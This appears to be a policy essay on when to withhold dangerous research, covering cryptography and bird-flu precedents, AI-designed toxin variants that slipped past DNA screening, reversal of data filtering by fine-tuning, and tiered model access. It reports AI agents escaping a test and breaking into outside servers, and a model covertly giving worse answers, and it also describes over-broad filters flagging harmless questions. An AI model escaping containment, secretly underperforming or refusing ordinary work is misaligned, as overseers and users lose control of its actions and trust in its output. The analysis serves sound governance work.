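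The NSA would reply promptly and explain any objection as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Even then, authors and journals were free to ignore the advice.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and objected to two, settling both cases with the authors. Davida, the only dissenter in the study group, feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one. He had some reason to, since Admiral Bobby Inman, a former head of the NSA who by 1982 was the CIA's deputy director, had twice warned scientists that the government might impose restraint if they didn't practise it (MacNeil-Lehrer Report, *Cryptography*, 1982). The NSA, by contrast, worried that a breakthrough paper would slip past it.

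Wallerstein doubted that the system would transfer easily to other fields. Cryptography had a few dozen researchers who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA understood the work as well as they did. AI conferences receive tens of thousands of papers a year. If reviewers objected at the same rate as the NSA, 20,000 papers would lead to about 870 disputes. Voluntary review could still work for a narrow subject within AI, such as ways to defeat the screening of DNA orders.

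### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams with US government funding altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use in place of people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent his to *Nature*.

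The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity for advice, though the board had no legal power over publication (*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). In December 2011 the board voted unanimously that the journals should leave out the details others would need to repeat the experiments (*Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*). Selected scientists were to get the full versions. In January flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work and later extended it to about a year.

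At the end of March 2012, the board reviewed revised manuscripts and changed its mind. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's (dvm360's *Avian flu studies are fit to print, says US biosecurity board*). It said the revised papers did not appear to make misuse immediately possible, and that new evidence showed that knowing the mutations might help health officials watch for them in nature (CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*).

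Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, complained in a letter that the meeting had been one-sided. The board heard how useful the mutations would be for surveillance, but nobody briefed it on whether existing surveillance could spot them in time, according to CTV News' *U.S. board urge limits on data in Dutch bird flu study*. This is a serious objection, because publishing the mutations helps only if someone can look for them. American and Dutch export rules also counted against redaction, because they were an obstacle to giving the missing details to selected scientists, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*.

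The Netherlands went further than the United States. European human rights law allows governments to restrict speech for national security if the restriction is set out in law and necessary in a democratic society. Judges examine prior restraints closely, but the presumption against them is not as strong as in American law. The Dutch government treated Fouchier's manuscript as a controlled export under the EU's rules on dual-use goods, and required a licence before he sent the revised version abroad for publication. He applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. A Dutch court ruled in 2013 that he had needed it, despite his argument that the work was basic research. An appeal court set that ruling aside on procedural grounds in 2015, without deciding whether he had needed a licence.

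### What spared ordinary science

| Precedent | Breadth | Who decides | Time limit | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | All data on nuclear weapons and materials, whoever produces it | The statute, then officials who declassify | None | A court, if the government seeks an injunction |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Patent applications only | A defence agency | One year, renewable without limit | Inside the government; no court had reviewed an order by 1980 |
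| Cryptography review | Manuscripts that authors chose to send | The author, after NSA advice | A "prompt" reply | Committee of five, with three members chosen outside the NSA |
| H5N1 papers | Two papers | Journals and authors in the US, after the board's advice | None | No formal appeal; the board reconsidered revised papers |

Voluntary review of cryptography papers disrupted research the least. The NSA reviewed individual papers, knew the subject, gave reasons where it could, and left the final decision to the author. The bird flu board also reviewed individual papers, but the argument over two manuscripts led a whole field to pause some experiments for a year. So an informal restriction can spread well beyond what officials asked for.

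None of the four had a firm deadline, which was one of the faults the Ninth Circuit found in the encryption rules. A better model is a 1980 grant from the National Science Foundation to the cryptographer Leonard Adleman. He had to report any result that might need classifying and delay publication for up to sixty days while officials reviewed it. A drafter could combine that limit with the cryptographers' appeal committee and let the author publish if no answer came in time. To suppress the paper after that, the government would have to persuade a judge.

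### Why AI methods are harder to keep secret

Mark and Scher compare chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science, but concede that the barriers to building AI are much lower. Judge Warren noted that a country that learned the secret of the hydrogen bomb would still need a large industry to build one. An AI method may need very little hardware, since about half of the innovations that Barnett studied would have been possible on eight chips.

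This makes a dangerous AI method more worrying to publish, since readers can use it sooner, but it also makes the method harder to suppress, since others can find it themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each group working on a problem has a 5% chance per year of finding the method independently. The chance that nobody else finds it within a year is 0.95⁴, or about 81%, with four groups, and 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, with 50 groups. Adding AI agents that do research has the same effect as adding groups.

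Secrecy has worked when few people could repeat a measurement. Around 1940, physicists led by Leo Szilard voluntarily withheld the finding that graphite absorbs few neutrons, which makes it a good material for a reactor. German scientists measured the absorption wrongly, gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Today hundreds of laboratories would probably repeat a measurement that important within weeks.

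The comparison with nuclear material fits a frontier model's weights better than it fits research papers, because the weights take a vast amount of computing to reproduce and a company can lock them up. If Mark and Scher are right about the First Amendment, weights also have less legal protection than papers. These are reasons to guard the most dangerous weights rather than censor research, except where a short delay in publication would let somebody fix a specific flaw.

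A rule that made AI training methods state secrets as soon as they were written down would be especially hard on safety researchers, who may create such a secret by accident. A physicist knows whether she is designing a bomb, but a researcher trying to make a model more honest may find that her method also makes it much more capable.

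## Deciding what to leave out of a paper or dataset

An author whose work could help an attacker can usually publish most of it. A paper about a weakness in chatbots might contain an explanation, some code and a list of prompts that exploit the weakness, and perhaps only the prompts are dangerous. Authors, journals and laboratories can therefore decide separately whether to publish each part.

### Going through the parts

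Research of this kind has up to six parts: the finding, the method, the code, the data, the model weights, and working examples such as the prompts. The author should ask three questions about each:

1. Who could use it to do harm, and couldn't manage without it?
2. Who needs it to defend against that harm, or to check that the finding is right?
3. How soon would attackers find it for themselves?

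The author can release any part of a paper or dataset that gives attackers almost nothing new. If someone is working on a fix, it makes sense to delay release until the fix is widely used. Parts that will stay dangerous but that defenders or other scientists need should go into vetted access, where only people whose identity and purpose have been checked can get them. The author can omit parts that attackers could use and nobody else needs.

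The parts of a publication help different people. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, point out that a new insight mostly helps skilled attackers who couldn't quite have reached it themselves. Code helps less skilled ones, and weights help people who can't afford to train a model. Publication makes the most difference to people in what the paper calls the "Goldilocks zone", who can apply the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it. An author who thinks only of foreign intelligence agencies, which could do the work anyway, will conclude that secrecy is pointless and overlook everyone less capable.

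Suppose a university group finds a technique that gets past the safeguards of several companies' chatbots. It might decide as follows:

| Part | Who could misuse it | Who needs it | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding that the weakness exists | Few people, without the method | Companies, regulators and customers | Tell the companies at once, and publish soon after |
| Method | Skilled attackers | Companies and other researchers | Delay for 90 days |
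| Code that writes the prompts automatically | Almost anyone | Researchers who test other models | Vetted access |
| Data: the harmful answers | Almost anyone | Almost nobody | Omit, but publish how often the technique worked |
| Weights of a model trained to write such prompts | Anyone with a suitable computer | A few evaluators | Vetted access |
| Working examples | Anyone | The companies | Send to the companies, and publish the ones that no longer work |

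An author can split a dataset in the same way. The research organisation Epoch AI published *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* with a public database of 1,196 models. Epoch removed the information about the models' safeguards from the database and shares it on request with people who have a legitimate interest.

Authors shouldn't answer the questions alone, because they want to publish. A journal could ask for a one-page record of the answers and show it to someone who would have to build the defence. The record should also give each withheld part a review date, since a dangerous part may become harmless within months.

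The third question causes the most trouble, because researchers often argue that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe want authors to disregard this, since everyone in a field can use the same excuse, and to ask instead what decision the whole field should adopt. That seems right for deciding whether to withhold something, but how long to delay should still depend on a rival's progress. If another group is three months from publishing, the people working on a fix need to know that they have about three months.

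### Why habits from software can mislead

People who find a flaw in software usually warn the maker, wait a while and then publish. Shevlane and Dafoe explain why this tends to help defenders. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to most users. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw on their own, so keeping it secret protects users less than it seems to.

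Other fields lack some of these advantages. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing the locks in every building by hand. Research on making a virus has little defensive value if nobody can develop a vaccine against it, and a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone design a better bunker.

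Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse often resembles these harder cases because it exploits ordinary social life. Criminals once used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. Nobody can patch people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, and the habit is usually useful. Software that detects AI-made content offers limited help. When the team behind Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, filtered its output with a detector, the articles that got through were harder to detect.

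In "The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more to help misuse than to prevent it in a significant fraction of cases. They considered only security, and an author also has to consider how the work could benefit medicine or science in general.

Some AI research now fits the software pattern better than it did in 2020. A company that hosts a model can fix a jailbreak for all its users at once, as Anthropic did when it added a classifier to Fable 5 within weeks of Amazon's report. A method for stripping the safeguards from an open-weight model is more like the master key, because nobody can update copies that people have already downloaded. So a 90-day delay makes sense for the jailbreak but achieves little for the stripping method unless someone is working on a defence.

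### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It published a paper and the smallest version of the model, with 124 million weights, but held back the larger versions and the training data. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's account of the release, lists the company's concerns as fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. OpenAI released a version with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

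According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), the delay was meant to give researchers time to test the model for bias, and everyone else time to prepare for misuse and get used to such models. OpenAI used the months to study the risks with outside partners. But nobody was working on a fix that would make the weights safe by a particular date, so it was hard to say when the delay should end.

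OpenAI also had limited control over the timing. Two master's students at Brown University built their own version and published it before OpenAI released the full model. They wanted to show that a malicious person could do the same and that withholding the weights was futile. One of them told Shevlane and Dafoe that software flaws often stay secret for only about a month. The students showed that people with their skills could rebuild the model, but not that most scammers could. Publishing their version meant that scammers no longer needed to rebuild it themselves.

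OpenAI reported minimal evidence of misuse by the time it released the full GPT-2 model. This could mean that the model was harmless, that the delay worked, or that nobody noticed the misuse. The first explanation is probably the main one, since GPT-2 was weak by later standards. Researchers lost several months of work with the larger versions, which was a small loss if OpenAI was truly unsure about the risk.

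Later developers also tried staged release, with mixed results. In 2022 Stability AI planned to let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on the company's servers before it released the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked after 12 days. A staged release therefore needs good security from the first day, including among the people who get early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggests that a neutral board should choose those people. If the developer chose them, an auditor might soften a bad result to avoid losing access.

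OpenAI itself kept the weights of its later language models private until it released gpt-oss in 2025.

### AI-redesigned toxins

Before a workshop in October 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and two colleagues used AI to rewrite the genetic code for the poison ricin. They sent the results to four companies that make DNA to order and screen the orders for dangerous sequences. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that nearly all the potentially harmful sequences passed. At the workshop, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council held up their paper and told them they probably shouldn't distribute it.

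They took the advice and turned the test into a larger study with the screening companies. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues used freely available design software to generate variants of dangerous proteins. They generated more than 75,000, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. The screening tools could not reliably detect the variants, so the researchers and the toolmakers wrote patches. In a second trial, the patched tools caught about 97% of the variants the team considered most dangerous, according to the trade publication GlobalSpec. The variants were computer predictions, so it is unclear how many would work as toxins.

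The finding met most of the conditions that make disclosure safe in software. A few toolmakers could fix the weakness centrally, they did so before publication, and DNA companies had to know about it to install the fix. Anyone with the free design software might also have found it. So the researchers were right to publish the finding after a delay. But the patches still missed about 3% of the most dangerous variants, and no fix for those was ready, which is a good reason to keep the sequences and some of the code out of the public paper.

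The withheld data and code went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva whose expert committee decides who gets them. Microsoft says IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by hazard and requires approved users to sign an agreement. The plan also allows the material to be declassified later, and another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Nobody had such a system ready for the H5N1 bird flu papers in 2012.

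The arrangement's weak point is that a committee can refuse a good scientist without anyone else finding out. It would help if IBBIS published how many requests it receives, how long it takes to answer them and how many it refuses. Applicants it turns down should also have somewhere to appeal.

### What withholding code still achieves

Authors who worry about misuse often publish the paper but withhold the code. That protects less than it used to, because AI agents can recreate the code. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit SecureBio, tested whether four AI models could rebuild three AI tools for biology and chemistry. Each agent received the training data and either the abstract or the full text of the tool's paper. It had 12 hours on one graphics chip, with no internet access.

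The agents did well on the two simpler tools, including ProteinMPNN, which designs a protein to fit a given shape. Claude Opus 5's copies of ProteinMPNN averaged 109.5% of the original's score on its main test when the agent had the full paper, and 101% when it had only the abstract. The agents also matched a molecule-design tool whose developers had never released its code. No agent clearly rebuilt the third and most complex tool, RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol got high scores on it, but only by submitting a list of known protein structures. An attempt cost between $13 and $31 on average, depending on the tool.

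These results overstate what an agent could do with an unfamiliar tool. Each agent knew which score it had to raise, and a copy that scores well on one test may still be worse than the original. Some agents seemed to remember ProteinMPNN's published code. The researchers also supplied the data, which might be the hardest thing to get.

Withholding the code for a fairly simple tool may not stop someone who has the data, and it may mainly inconvenience scientists who want to check the work. Restricting the data looks more promising, and Muthupandiyan and colleagues say their findings support exploring it.

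### Restricting a narrow band of biological data

Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, propose that governments and research funders restrict a small set of data about pathogens and reassess the restrictions regularly. A companion paper by Bloomfield and colleagues sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, each with its own controls:

| Level | Data | Proposed control |
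|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority | None |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and limits on bulk downloads |
| 2 | Results on host range, survival outside the host and evasion of detection, for virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Check of the user's identity |
| 3 | Results on transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and resistance to treatment, for virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of each use, in a secure research environment |
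| 4 | Results on variants that are worse than the natural virus in these ways, for families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance, with the tightest security |

In a secure research environment, scientists send their code to the data and take away only results that somebody has checked. They could train a model there, but couldn't remove its weights if they trained it on the most hazardous data. Such environments already exist for medical records, though not for training large AI models, and they are expensive. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for one that small laboratories can use.

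Under the proposal, a project's lead scientist would classify the data before collecting any, ideally with a simple tool. A local committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and scientists could appeal to an independent body. A new Pathogen Data Board would write the rules and review the most worrying experiments itself. The rules would apply to companies as well as to scientists with government grants. The proposal reflects lessons from NIH's committees on human genetic data, which can take months to answer a request and whose refusals are hard or impossible to appeal.

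Restrictions would also lift for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, because scientists need to share data immediately. The exception should take effect automatically when a health agency declares an outbreak, since waiting for a board to meet would delay laboratories during the most important days.

"Narrow" describes levels 3 and 4 well, but not level 1, which covers the same viruses as the exclusion from Evo 2's training data. A plant scientist would need an account and might run into a download limit. That is a much smaller burden than losing the data, but it has little security benefit. Level 1 could start with viruses that infect people and their close relatives.

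The rules would cover only new data because, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) explains, nobody can recall high-risk data once it is on the open web. Bloomfield and colleagues are betting that future experiments, especially those that measure what a mutation does, will matter more to dangerous models than the sequences already in public databases. They admit that some models use sequences alone to predict how well a virus will survive and spread, and that they would have to revise the levels if this approach works well in general.

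### Removing data before training

Developers can also leave hazardous data out of a model's training, as the makers of ESM3 and Evo 2 did. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that some developers have cited this filtering to justify releasing weights. In October 2026, a team from the institute and several universities published the most careful test of the method so far.

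In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues trained copies of ESM-2, a widely used model that learns about proteins by predicting hidden parts of them. The copies came in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights. The team trained some on all the data and others on filtered data, with filters ranging from one that removed only proteins of viruses that infect humans to one that removed all viral proteins and their close relatives. They then tested every model on viral and non-viral proteins.

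Filtering reduced the models' ability on viral proteins and barely affected their ability on other proteins. One test measured how well the models predicted the effects of mutations, scored by correlation with laboratory measurements. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for unfiltered models but only 0.071 for models trained without viral proteins, so filtering had a greater effect on larger models. On non-viral proteins, the correlation rose by about 0.23 in both cases.

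For the largest model, most of the decline in predicting mutations came from retroviruses, the family that ESM-2 handles best. Predictions hardly changed for the family that includes influenza, where the model had little ability for the filter to remove. Maiwald and colleagues measured skill at prediction tasks, not the ability to cause harm, which no existing benchmark measures for such models.

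The results support narrow filtering over broad filtering, at least for the second-largest model. Removing all viral proteins and their relatives took out 4.8% of the data, while removing only those of human-infecting viruses took out 0.11%. The broad filter removed 42 times as much data but made the model's guesses about viral proteins worse by only 1.6 times as much. Guesses about virus families that stayed in the data were mostly unaffected. Developers could filter out human-infecting viruses and still give the plant scientist a useful tool, although the broad filter's advantage was larger in bigger models.

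Anyone with the weights can reverse the filtering by *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on new data. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on viral proteins, they recovered almost all of the lost ability. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours of H100 time and cost $47 to $79. That is less than half of one per cent of the roughly $19,000 the original training would have cost at the same prices, estimated with the usual rule of thumb for training computation.

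### Comparing proteins with text

The results of an earlier study of language models seem much more hopeful. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The text, which they found with a keyword list and a classifier, made up 8% to 9% of the dataset, according to the University of Oxford (2025). Removing it did not make the models worse at other subjects, and they resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of similar text. Safeguards that developers add after training often fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

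| | Protein models (Maiwald and colleagues) | Language models (*Deep Ignorance*) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 3 billion weights | 6.9 billion weights |
| Share of data removed | Up to 4.8% | 8% to 9% |
| Effect on other abilities | Almost none | None found |
| Cost of undoing it | $47 to $79 | About $50 |
| What else an attacker needs | Sequences from public databases | A suitable collection of text |

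Maiwald and colleagues estimated the $50 from the computing time that O'Brien and colleagues reported, so the two studies agree closely about the cost of computing. O'Brien and colleagues call filtering tamper-resistant because they were comparing it with weaker safeguards, while Maiwald and colleagues say it isn't durable because they were asking whether it would stop somebody with a modest budget.

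The more important difference is that virologists have already put the protein sequences into tidy public databases. Someone who wanted to retrain a language model would have to find and prepare millions of words of the right text, and might not know which text was right. But a filtered language model can still use hazardous information that a user puts into the prompt, so a person who has the right document doesn't need to retrain the model.

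Filtering is more useful when the developer keeps the weights, because outsiders then can't fine-tune the model unless the developer allows it. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Anthropic removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data, a score for harmful knowledge fell by 33% relative to the level of random guessing, without hurting useful abilities. For open-weight models, a regulator shouldn't accept filtering by itself as proof that a release is safe. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that controlling access to the models or the data may also be necessary.

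They applied some of this caution to their own paper. They published the finding and described the method in enough detail for others to repeat it, but withheld the weights, the filtered data and the fine-tuning code. If coding agents can rebuild simple tools from a description, withholding the code won't delay a capable attacker for long. The case for publishing is that developers and regulators need the finding if they have been relying on filtering.

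### When secrecy hides safety findings

Whoever decides what is too sensitive to publish can also hide bad news. This is a particular danger in AI because developers and governments control most of the evidence about the strongest models.

In June 2026, officials reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main office for testing AI models, to stop publishing its evaluations. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* says this happened days after President Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government new models 30 days before release. The order divided the testing among several agencies, including the National Security Agency, rather than giving CAISI the main role.

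There are good reasons to keep some of an evaluation secret. Test questions about weapons can be dangerous in themselves, and developers can train a model to pass a test they have seen. Neither reason applies to the main results, such as whether a model passed a threshold, how many hours the testers spent on it and how confident they were. When the government restricted Fable 5, outsiders had to rely on accounts from Anthropic and from experts to whom it had shown the evidence. A published evaluation would have let them judge for themselves whether the model was unusually dangerous.

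OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers is harder to judge. The company said on 9 October 2026 that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust", after an investigation found that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but didn't explain in detail what the three had done.

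The researchers accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed over how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI possible to monitor, and he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. The three researchers said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had made staff less willing to disagree openly about safety.

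Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared. A company can't let each employee decide which secrets to send out, and being allowed to talk to an evaluator doesn't mean being allowed to send it everything. But OpenAI wrote the policy, investigated the breach and chose the penalty, and METR was examining OpenAI's failure. If three researchers are dismissed and nobody will say exactly why, their colleagues have good reason to tell the next evaluator less, even if the company acted fairly.

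A company can prevent much of this by agreeing in advance with an evaluator on a list of what staff may share. Staff should give the evaluator all findings and logs from an incident, except customers' personal data. Sharing training methods or unpatched security flaws might require approval from a named manager, who would have to decide within, say, three working days. If the manager refused, the evaluator could appeal to someone who doesn't answer to the company's executives, and could state in its report that the company had withheld something. The company could not dismiss staff for following the list, and it would have a clear case against anyone who ignored it.

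## Limiting what a public model will do, and vetting who gets more

A company that hosts its own model can offer a restricted version to the public and a less restricted one to people it has vetted. Anthropic and OpenAI both do this for cybersecurity, and Anthropic also does it for biology. The arrangement suits security firms and biology labs that can prove what they do, but it has suited AI researchers less well. In June 2026, Anthropic limited how much Claude Fable 5 would help with building advanced AI, and at first hid from users when the limit was on.

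### One model in two versions

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are still one underlying model with two sets of safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, the less restricted version.

If one of Fable's classifiers flags a request, an older model usually answers instead, which is called fallback, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists Opus 4.8 as the usual fallback for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Programmers who connect their own software to Fable have to set up fallback themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 explains that when the model came out, programmers who hadn't done this got a refusal and a reason for each flagged request.

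A company can use a wider filter if it sends suspicious-looking questions to another model instead of refusing them, because people whose questions are harmless still get a decent answer. Anthropic did this in June. Its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, says that most biology and chemistry requests would go to Opus 4.8 for the time being, because the company wanted to release the model quickly. For about a day, even the question "What is protein?" set off the filter, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

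Anthropic then narrowed the biology filter. The classifier learns from written rules about what to flag and what to allow. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how staff rewrote the rules to set out harmless uses in detail, asked experts to comment, made new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. Doing all this before release would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Starting broad and narrowing later is reasonable when the penalty for being flagged is a weaker answer and the company can retrain in weeks, but it would be a bad way to write a statute.

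Classifiers check what the user types, along with files, search results and anything else the model reads (van de Meer, 2026, *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*). Sebastian van de Meer, a German security researcher, kept setting them off while tracking down a bug in the FreeBSD operating system. This is awkward for safety researchers, whose ordinary data includes jailbreak prompts and transcripts of models misbehaving.

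Fallback can lower performance more than its overall frequency suggests. Anthropic said at launch that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. But on Terminal-Bench, which has 89 tasks that a model does by typing commands into a computer, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts fell back to Opus 4.8 partway through. Fable scored 84.3%, against 88% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus. If Opus had done a random fifth of the tasks, Fable would have scored about 1.1 points below Mythos (0.209 × 5.3), but it scored 3.7 below. Perhaps the flagged tasks were ones that Opus does poorly on, or Opus has trouble taking over a half-finished task. Some of the gap may also be chance, since there are so few tasks.

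The gap for Fable 5.1 was 5.1 points. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a developer's blog post, points out that none of the tasks involved cybersecurity. It adds that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of the safeguards ran on the fallback model. Attackers could use that older model anyway, which makes the result less alarming.

OpenAI has a similar system. In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported that OpenAI was vetting security researchers and organisations and giving them a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails to hunt for bugs, study malware and reverse-engineer attacks. Anthropic's comparison table for Fable 5.2 includes a model called GPT-6 Cyber, so OpenAI's newest generation seems to have a separate version for this work too.

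A company can also let customers use a model's output without giving them direct access to the model. Claude Security scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests patches. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, Claude Security runs on Mythos 5.1 and is available to every enterprise customer, although direct access to Mythos requires vetting. Something similar could work for safety research. An outside researcher could send in a test, and the company could run it on the unrestricted model and return the scores.

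### The hidden limit on AI development

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card, a document that describes a model's abilities and risks. On page 13 it disclosed that Fable would be less effective at "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. It gave three examples:

- building pretraining pipelines, the software that prepares the data and runs pretraining
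- building the infrastructure that spreads training across many chips
- designing machine-learning accelerators, which are chips for AI

When Fable handed a cybersecurity or biology request to another model, it told the user. For AI development requests, it would keep answering but give worse answers without users knowing. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage, which lists three methods. Anthropic could alter the user's prompt before the model read it, add *steering vectors* (sets of numbers that push the model's behaviour in some direction) to the model's internal activity, or use a small amount of extra training that changes only a few of the weights.

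Anthropic expected these methods to have "minimal behavioral impact" beyond the intended effect, according to the passage in Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Early prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, with apparent distress, but Anthropic found no increase in distress with the version it launched.

The original card estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Anthropic deleted this estimate when it revised the card two days later. The "less than 5% of sessions" in the launch announcement is a separate figure, which covers the visible safeguards. Within the affected organisations, the share of requests limited would have been higher than 0.03%. If they made up 0.1% of customers and sent an average amount of traffic, the limit would have affected about 30% of their requests, or about 3% if they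 sent ten times the average.

#### Anthropic's reasons

The company mainly worried that Fable would help other developers build dangerous systems without adequate safeguards, though it said it was uncertain how severe this risk was. It also said that its terms of service already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, and that enforcing this rule technically would avoid helping those most willing to break it.

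A spokesperson later said that Anthropic also didn't want Claude to erode the lead the United States and its allies have in advanced chips and in the software that gets the most out of them, for example by improving an adversary's chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). This is a decent argument for limiting who gets help with chip design, but not for giving an American university worse help with a pretraining pipeline.

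#### The objections

Nathan Lambert called the policy "appalling" and anti-science. In his view, a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying the user is misaligned by definition. He asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier for AI research as it had for everything else (Interconnects).

Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the limits "secret sabotage". He thought they strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Outsiders can't easily test that suspicion, because the same limits would protect both the public and Anthropic's lead, but they can look at who gets an exemption. If the danger comes from rival developers with poor safeguards, exempting a vetted academic who will never train a frontier model doesn't reduce safety.

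Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic was still letting itself use its best model for frontier research. He proposed instead that the lab with the top model should not use it for such work, while everyone else could. He argued that the frontier would then, by definition, stand still. But it would still move, because the second-placed lab could use the top model to overtake the first, and then a third could overtake the second. Howard was right, though, that Anthropic's limit did nothing to slow Anthropic. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR has since estimated that AI speeds up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9.

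Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews each major model at length, argued in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic had every right to stop others from using Fable to build frontier models, even for competitive reasons, but that hiding the restriction was a serious mistake.

#### The reversal

Anthropic backed down on the evening of 10 June and revised the system card on 11 June. From then on, it would send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and tell the user every time. The company apologised, saying, "We made the wrong tradeoff." The revised card still lists the same three kinds of work and states that the classifiers shouldn't affect the vast majority of AI research.

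The visible filter also makes mistakes. One reader of Lambert's follow-up post complained that Fable had flagged a question about why an obscure 2012 reinforcement learning paper had so few successors. That is annoying, but the reader knew the question had been flagged and could ask elsewhere.

### How a hidden limit spoils research

Suppose a university group compares two models as assistants for AI safety research, using 100 tasks. Model A would normally succeed at 80% of them, but a hidden limit halves its success rate on 30 of the tasks. Its measured score is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 40 = 68%. Model B has no hidden limit and scores 72%. The group will report that B is better and will be unable to detect the mistake from its data. If a notice had appeared on the 30 limited tasks, the group could have reported them separately.

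The problem is worse for tests of dangerous abilities, because the error makes the model seem safer than it is. An outside evaluator testing whether Fable can automate AI research would have to send exactly the kind of requests on which the limit weakened its answers. She would therefore underestimate the model that Anthropic's own staff were using. Anthropic gives some evaluators, such as METR, other versions to test, but that helps only the evaluators it invites.

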